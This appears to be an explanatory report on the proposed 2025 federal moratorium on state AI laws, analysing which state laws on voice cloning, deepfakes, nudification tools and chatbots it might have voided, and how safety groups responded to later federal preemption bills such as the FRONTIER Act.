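Tennessee enacted the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act on 26 March 2024, and it took effect that July. The act extended the state's right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, to cover their voices, whether real or simulated. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who offers a tool whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission.

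Haykel rated the act only possibly void because the outcome would depend on whether a court considered the 2024 act alone or the whole publicity statute. Considered alone, the act would be a new law about AI imitations, which the moratorium would block. But a court could instead treat it as a recent amendment closing a loophole in a statute that bars exploiting someone's identity by any means. Tennessee could then argue that the statute was generally applicable. Haykel expected litigation but did not predict who would win.

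Tennessee's argument looks strong for the voice rule, which would apply equally to a human impersonator, but weaker for the rule on tools, since voice-cloning software is the obvious target. Tennessee could also have used the House text's exception for criminal penalties, because its publicity statute makes unauthorized use a misdemeanor as well as grounds for a lawsuit.

### Blackburn's compromise

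Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, cared a great deal about the threat to the ELVIS Act, which the state's music industry had pushed for. On 29 June 2025 she and Ted Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and added exceptions for state laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses.

The exceptions applied only to laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents replied that a law written to deal with a problem AI created will by design burden AI more than other technology, and the ELVIS Act was one of their main examples. Haykel had raised the same issue about the earlier texts, and the compromise did not resolve it. A court that judged the 2024 amendment alone could easily have found the burden disproportionate.

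Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June, a day after announcing it. She said the wording could let large technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives, and that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal ones. She then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to strike the ban, which the Senate approved the next morning.

### Deepfake laws that existed in May 2025

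Deepfakes are synthetic audio, images or video that convincingly show real people saying or doing things they did not. Virginia's HB 2124, enacted on 24 March 2025, makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud or defamation, according to Haykel. It also lets the person shown in the content sue for damages and legal fees. The House text's exception for criminal penalties could have preserved the criminal provision while the moratorium blocked the right to sue.

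The moratorium would not have affected Virginia's criminal offense. Haykel judged that it might have voided the right to sue, depending on whether tools for making synthetic content met the bill's definitions of AI. Most modern deepfake tools surely would have. The better argument for preserving victims' right to sue was that the bill did not mention private lawsuits. If that argument failed, victims could still have relied on older fraud and defamation law, which covers forged videos as well as forged letters.

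Wisconsin's AB 664, enacted on 21 March 2024, requires paid political ads to disclose their use of synthetic audio or video and makes violators civilly liable. It has no criminal penalties, so the moratorium's exception for them would not have applied. Wisconsin would also have struggled to argue that the law was generally applicable, since it requires disclosure only for AI-made content.

Wisconsin would have had to defend AB 664 earlier in the test, at the question of whether the law regulates AI at all. A campaign can obey the law without changing the AI system it used, and the law requires nothing of the system's developer. Both facts support Haykel's point that the law might regulate only AI's outputs. An opponent could have answered that "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems includes limiting what people do with them. Wisconsin probably had the better argument,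 because the moratorium's list of requirements is mostly about how companies design, document and sell AI. But if a court had accepted that argument for every law about outputs, the ban would have lost much of its force, which is a reason to doubt that a court would have accepted it.

Election deepfake laws also face constitutional challenges unrelated to the moratorium. A court blocked California's law on free speech grounds, while Minnesota's had survived a challenge from Musk's company as of July 2026, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026).

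### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota went further in 2026 with HF 1606, which came too late for the moratorium to threaten it directly. Most laws on sexual deepfakes punish the people who make or share the images, but HF 1606 applies to website operators and software developers. It bars them from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. The penalty is $500,000 per violation.

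xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that Minnesota could ban the distribution of AI nudes of people who had not consented. But it argued that this law also covers images whose subjects agreed to them, defines intimate parts too broadly, and gives no protection to companies that try in good faith to stop misuse.

District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. He relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The Eighth Circuit appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026).

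Minnesota's HF 1606 would probably have been unenforceable under the moratorium. The state could not have used Wisconsin's argument about outputs, because HF 1606 restricts the tools themselves. It could not have used the criminal exception either, because the law is, in Frank's words, "a civil statute" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). Minnesota might have argued that the ban treats ordinary photo-editing software the same way as AI tools, but xAI would have quoted Frank's description of the law as a response to "unique harms stemming from the new technology".

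Federal law would still have given victims some help. The moratorium would not have affected federal requirements, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites and apps to have a process for removing such images. However, the Act doesn't stop a company from offering the tool.

### Chatbot laws

Two of the main chatbot laws existed when Guthrie released his moratorium text. Utah's SB 149 dates from March 2024. New York's law covers companion chatbots, which sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. The state passed it as part of its budget, and Hochul signed it on 9 May 2025, two days before Guthrie's release. California's SB 243 was still a bill then, and Newsom signed it that October.

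| Law | Telling users it is AI | Self-harm | Minors | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 149 | In certain consumer dealings | No rule | No rule | 1 May 2024 |
| New York companion law | At the start, then at least every three hours in long conversations | Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | No separate rule | 5 November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | Operators must have a prevention protocol and publish it | Reminders every three hours to take a break; limits on sexual content | 1 January 2026 |
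| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Yes | Operators must have a response protocol | Age estimation; safeguards against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence; privacy and account tools | 1 January 2027 |

Haykel rated Utah's law likely void because it requires disclosures about generative AI and creates civil liability for consumer protection violations that involve AI. The practical loss would have been smaller than that rating suggests. If a Utah shop's chatbot gave a customer false information about a refund, the state could probably still have pursued the shop under its general ban on deceptive practices, but it would have lost the power to make the shop disclose that the customer was talking to a chatbot.

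New York would have lost more. Its law requires chatbot operators to watch for suicidal users and send them to a crisis line, and general consumer law has no close equivalent. This duty also applies to the chatbot's design and performance, so the argument about outputs would not have helped much. The law has only civil penalties, so it would have failed every step of the moratorium's test.

SB 243 fails the test for the same reasons, but the moratorium may not have stopped private lawsuits, and SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The child-safety exception in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise might also have protected part of SB 243. However, the compromise's condition could have removed that protection, because a companion chatbot law burdens AI almost by definition.

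States added more chatbot rules in 2026. Besides the duties in the table, Colorado's law forbids operators to present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Connecticut's new AI statute includes companion chatbot rules, with protections for children, that also start on 1 January 2027, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Colorado's operators will have to report each year on how well their safeguards work, and the attorney general is setting the required contents of those reports in the same rulemaking that covers SB 26-189.

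## How AI safety researchers and organizations judged preemption

Most of the moratorium's opponents came from outside AI safety and feared that states would lose the power to protect children, consumers and workers from harms AI was already causing. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk agreed, but they also wanted states to remain able to set safety rules for the most capable models. Both could simply oppose the ban in 2025, but their interests began to diverge in 2026, when members of Congress offered federal safety rules that would displace state ones.

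### The wider coalition

The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects statements from 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and a coalition of 140 civil society organizations. The governors objected that Congress was burying the ban in a budget bill without a proper public debate. The conservative Heritage Foundation said the ban would override state action against "Big Tech's worst abuses" without putting federal safeguards in its place. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights worried about patients wrongly denied care by an automated system.

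The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the ban would stop injured people from suing. Its view supports Cantwell's reading of the text, though trial lawyers have a stake in the question.

On 21 May 2025, the day before the House vote, Common Sense Media (2025) released a letter from 77 organizations, most of it about children. The signatories wrote that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control". They said states would no longer be able to legislate on sexualized AI companions, social media algorithms or whistleblower protection. Of these, only whistleblower protection had much to do with catastrophic risk.

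### What the safety groups objected to

Encode, an advocacy group that works on child safety and frontier AI, helped lead that letter. Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, argued that large technology companies already knew how to stall bills in Congress and now wanted to take away the states' power to regulate them.

ARI did not object to preemption in principle. Besides the savings for small firms, Haykel thought a single federal regime could give businesses legal clarity and help American firms compete abroad. But he would accept preemption only if Congress first adopted a national framework that served the public about as well as the state laws it displaced.

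Three days after Guthrie released the ban, the cognitive scientist and AI industry critic Gary Marcus and the Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester published an essay against it. In the title, they urged Congress not to "Cut States off at the Knees".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known version of the argument in a June 2025 *New York Times* essay. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes him calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He believed AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard for AI developers.

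Anthropic stood to benefit from that proposal. The major developers already publish safety frameworks, so a transparency rule would require little extra work from them and would bind any rival that doesn't publish one. But Amodei opposed a ban that would have freed his own company from state AI rules for a decade, so self-interest can't fully explain his position.

These arguments are more about politics than alignment. They depend on how fast AI changes and how Congress behaves, and alignment researchers have no special authority on Congress.

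### The case for the ban

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, and Adam Thierer of R Street made the case for preemption in *1,000 AI Bills*, published two days before Guthrie's text. State legislatures were considering about 1,000 AI bills. They argued that a company selling one product nationwide would have to follow whatever rules emerged, and that a startup can afford far less legal advice than Google. Frazier then defended the ten-year pause itself in the magazine *Reason*.

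Most bills fail, so a thousand bills will not become a thousand laws. Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws that the ban would affect. But the argument for preemption doesn't depend on the exact number. A model trained in California is used in every state, so if California changes how developers train models, it also changes the product for people in Ohio, who had no vote on the matter.

An essay in Lawfare uses this point to divide regulation between local and national governments. It argues that a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI can stay local because it affects only that community, while rules on how companies develop models should be national because they affect everyone. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer, drafted a similar federal statute. His draft keeps state authority over the uses of AI and over general law, but treats state rules on model design, training,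 evaluation or release as a burden on interstate commerce.

Ball also objected to a patchwork of state laws on safety grounds, saying it "fragments safety practices". Presumably, satisfying several regulators takes effort that a developer could have spent on one good safety program.

This is a strong argument for a national standard but a much weaker one for the moratorium, which set no standard and would also have blocked state rules on how AI is used. Ball's division would have let Illinois keep its law on AI in hiring, but New York's RAISE Act is the kind of law he would displace. The division would therefore preserve the laws that matter least for catastrophic risk, and a safety group has reason to accept it only if the federal replacement is good.

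### Whether ten years was too long

Supporters could reply to Amodei that Congress can repeal its own ban at any time, and that even Obernolte didn't want it to last ten years. But repeal takes a new law, and companies that benefited from the ban would have had little reason to help pass one.

The speed of events since then supports Amodei's argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reported that by August 2026 the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. Just over a year earlier, Republicans had tried to stop states from regulating AI until 2035.

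The ban's length was probably not the main problem, though. Opponents also rejected the five-year Blackburn–Cruz compromise, and in 2026 some rejected a three-year ban. Without federal rules to replace the blocked state laws, a shorter ban would still leave the same gap in regulation while it lasted.

### Whether state laws help or hinder Congress

Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, another leader of the letter, thought a ban would give technology companies "all the leverage to stop federal legislation". Companies that no state can regulate lose nothing if Congress fails to act. Supporters of the ban instead expected state laws to hinder federal legislation by locking in conflicting rules before Congress could write a common one.

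Hiner's prediction has held up better so far. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws after the ban failed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and the federal drafts of 2026 borrow heavily from California's law, including its $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk. The state laws were not the only cause, since several serious AI incidents also pushed Congress to act.

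On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### Whether to defend laws about other harms

No frontier safety law was in force in May 2025, so the moratorium would have blocked almost no existing law that mattered to someone concerned only with catastrophic risk. Such a person might have wondered why safety groups were defending rules on deepfakes and job applications. In its statement in the committee's list, Encode discussed deepfake pornography and fraud but not catastrophe.

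The best answer is that opposing the whole clause was tactically necessary, because the moratorium didn't distinguish between kinds of AI law and nobody could protect a future RAISE Act any other way. Concern about frontier safety alone would also never have produced a 99–1 vote, since Blackburn, the governors and the attorneys general mainly cared about other issues.

One drawback of the alliance was that it put safety groups on the side of laws such as Colorado's first AI Act, whose impact assessments did little to address catastrophic risk.

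### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", pursued much of the moratorium's aim without Congress. It relied on court challenges, beginning with the one in Colorado. Five House Democrats proposed the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order. *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from Rep. Don Beyer's office, calls the order a "White House AI Moratorium".

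In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute that would stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and would decide how their own police and schools use AI. This is close to Ball's division and much narrower than the moratorium. But the White House remained skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so safety groups still had no strong federal replacement to consider.

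### The June 2026 draft

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered one on 4 June. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes what companies would have owed in return:

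- Developers with revenue above $500 million would publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, the security of model weights and risks from internal use.
- Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.
- State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

Under the draft, outside auditors called independent verification organizations would also check the companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license these auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the industry disliked the audits.

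The draft would have displaced (the sponsors' word was "federalized") the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with California's AB 2013 on training data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defends displacing AB 2013 in a guide, arguing that the law applies to startups as well as large companies, while the draft would concentrate disclosure on frontier developers. A federal agency would have written voluntary standards to replace California's mandatory labels on AI content.

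Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the preemption a "generational mistake". States can currently build on whatever minimum protections exist, and he thought the draft would make the federal rules a maximum. ARI had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it did too little to justify its preemption.

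Critics also doubted that the preemption was as narrow as it looked. For example, New York's companion chatbot law imposes a duty to detect suicidal users, which a court could treat as a rule about either deploying or developing a chatbot.

The Institute for Law & AI was more favorable, calling the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but it also concluded that Congress should not pass it in that form. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

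### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors responded within seven weeks by introducing the draft's frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees, including Guthrie's (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill kept the audits and safety frameworks and placed them under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Preemption now covered only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addressed. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. But the three-year limit was gone, so the narrower preemption would be permanent.

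Most of the favorable reactions below come from two releases by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *What They're Saying* and *ICYMI*. A sponsor naturally picks the most favorable quotations, but several of these include reservations. The critical response is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

| Group | Judgment of the July bill | Changes it wanted |
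|---|---|---|
| Institute for Law & AI (Charlie Bullock) | "By far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" | Fixes to "some flaws" |
| Encode (Nathan Calvin) | "Meaningfully better" than the June draft | "Some important issues remain" |
| AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Strongest federal proposal to date | Keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready; clarify the audit rules |
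| Secure AI Now | Strongest federal frontier bill to date | Not perfect, but no specific change named |
| Public Knowledge, a consumer group | Best proposal so far, after opposing the June draft | None reported by the sponsor |
| ARI | Improved, with "key concerns" | Fix the timing and breadth of preemption; add a time limit and a channel for whistleblowers |

ARI's complaint about timing is the most serious. The bill relied on a private market of auditors that would take years to develop, while preemption would begin immediately. New York would lose the power to enforce RAISE long before anyone could properly audit the companies the law covers. That would recreate the gap Haykel had objected to in 2025, though only for catastrophic risk. AVERI supported the bill but wanted the same problem fixed, which suggests that the objection wasn't just reflexive opposition to preemption.

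ARI also disliked letting the developer of a dangerous model weigh the costs and benefits and make the first decision on releasing it. The government could halt deployment, but only as a check on a company with strong reasons to go ahead.

The new federal office raised another doubt, since its quality matters a great deal if Congress displaces state regulators. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the June draft had authorized $100 million a year for three years and included special powers to hire technical experts at higher pay. The July bill did little more than define the Under Secretary's position. The post also expresses low expectations of CAISI, partly because the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had recently left it.

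Public Knowledge and ARI wanted different things from the revision. The sponsors won Public Knowledge's support by narrowing preemption to catastrophic risk, which protected the consumer and privacy laws the group cared about. But they still proposed to displace state laws on catastrophic risk, which frontier safety groups had the most reason to keep.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own federal bill among lawmakers, and *Politico* published a leaked copy on 16 October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could use up the political opportunity to pass anything stronger.

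Other safety advocates also criticized the draft, and within days Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's 2025 argument that a ban without a federal plan is dangerous doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. But the episode is a good reason to judge a company's federal plan separately from its argument that a federal plan is needed.

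### Bills that leave stricter state laws alone

By then, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had published its own federal blueprint, in which it accepted narrow preemption on conditions. It wanted the government to provide independent safety checks first, and to hand them over to approved private auditors only if a healthy market for such auditors developed.

Other lawmakers then went further than ARI had asked. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy,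 a Utah Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The three released a full draft on 2 December.

Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff of California has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that none of the three bills preempts stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

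A federal floor meets the main objection that ARI and Encode raised in 2025. If Congress gave companies two weeks to report an incident, for example, New York could still require a report within 72 hours. A floor does much less to satisfy Frazier, Thierer and Ball, who wanted one national set of rules for developers. It also gives the industry less reason to support a federal bill, since companies would take on new federal duties while still having to follow state ones.
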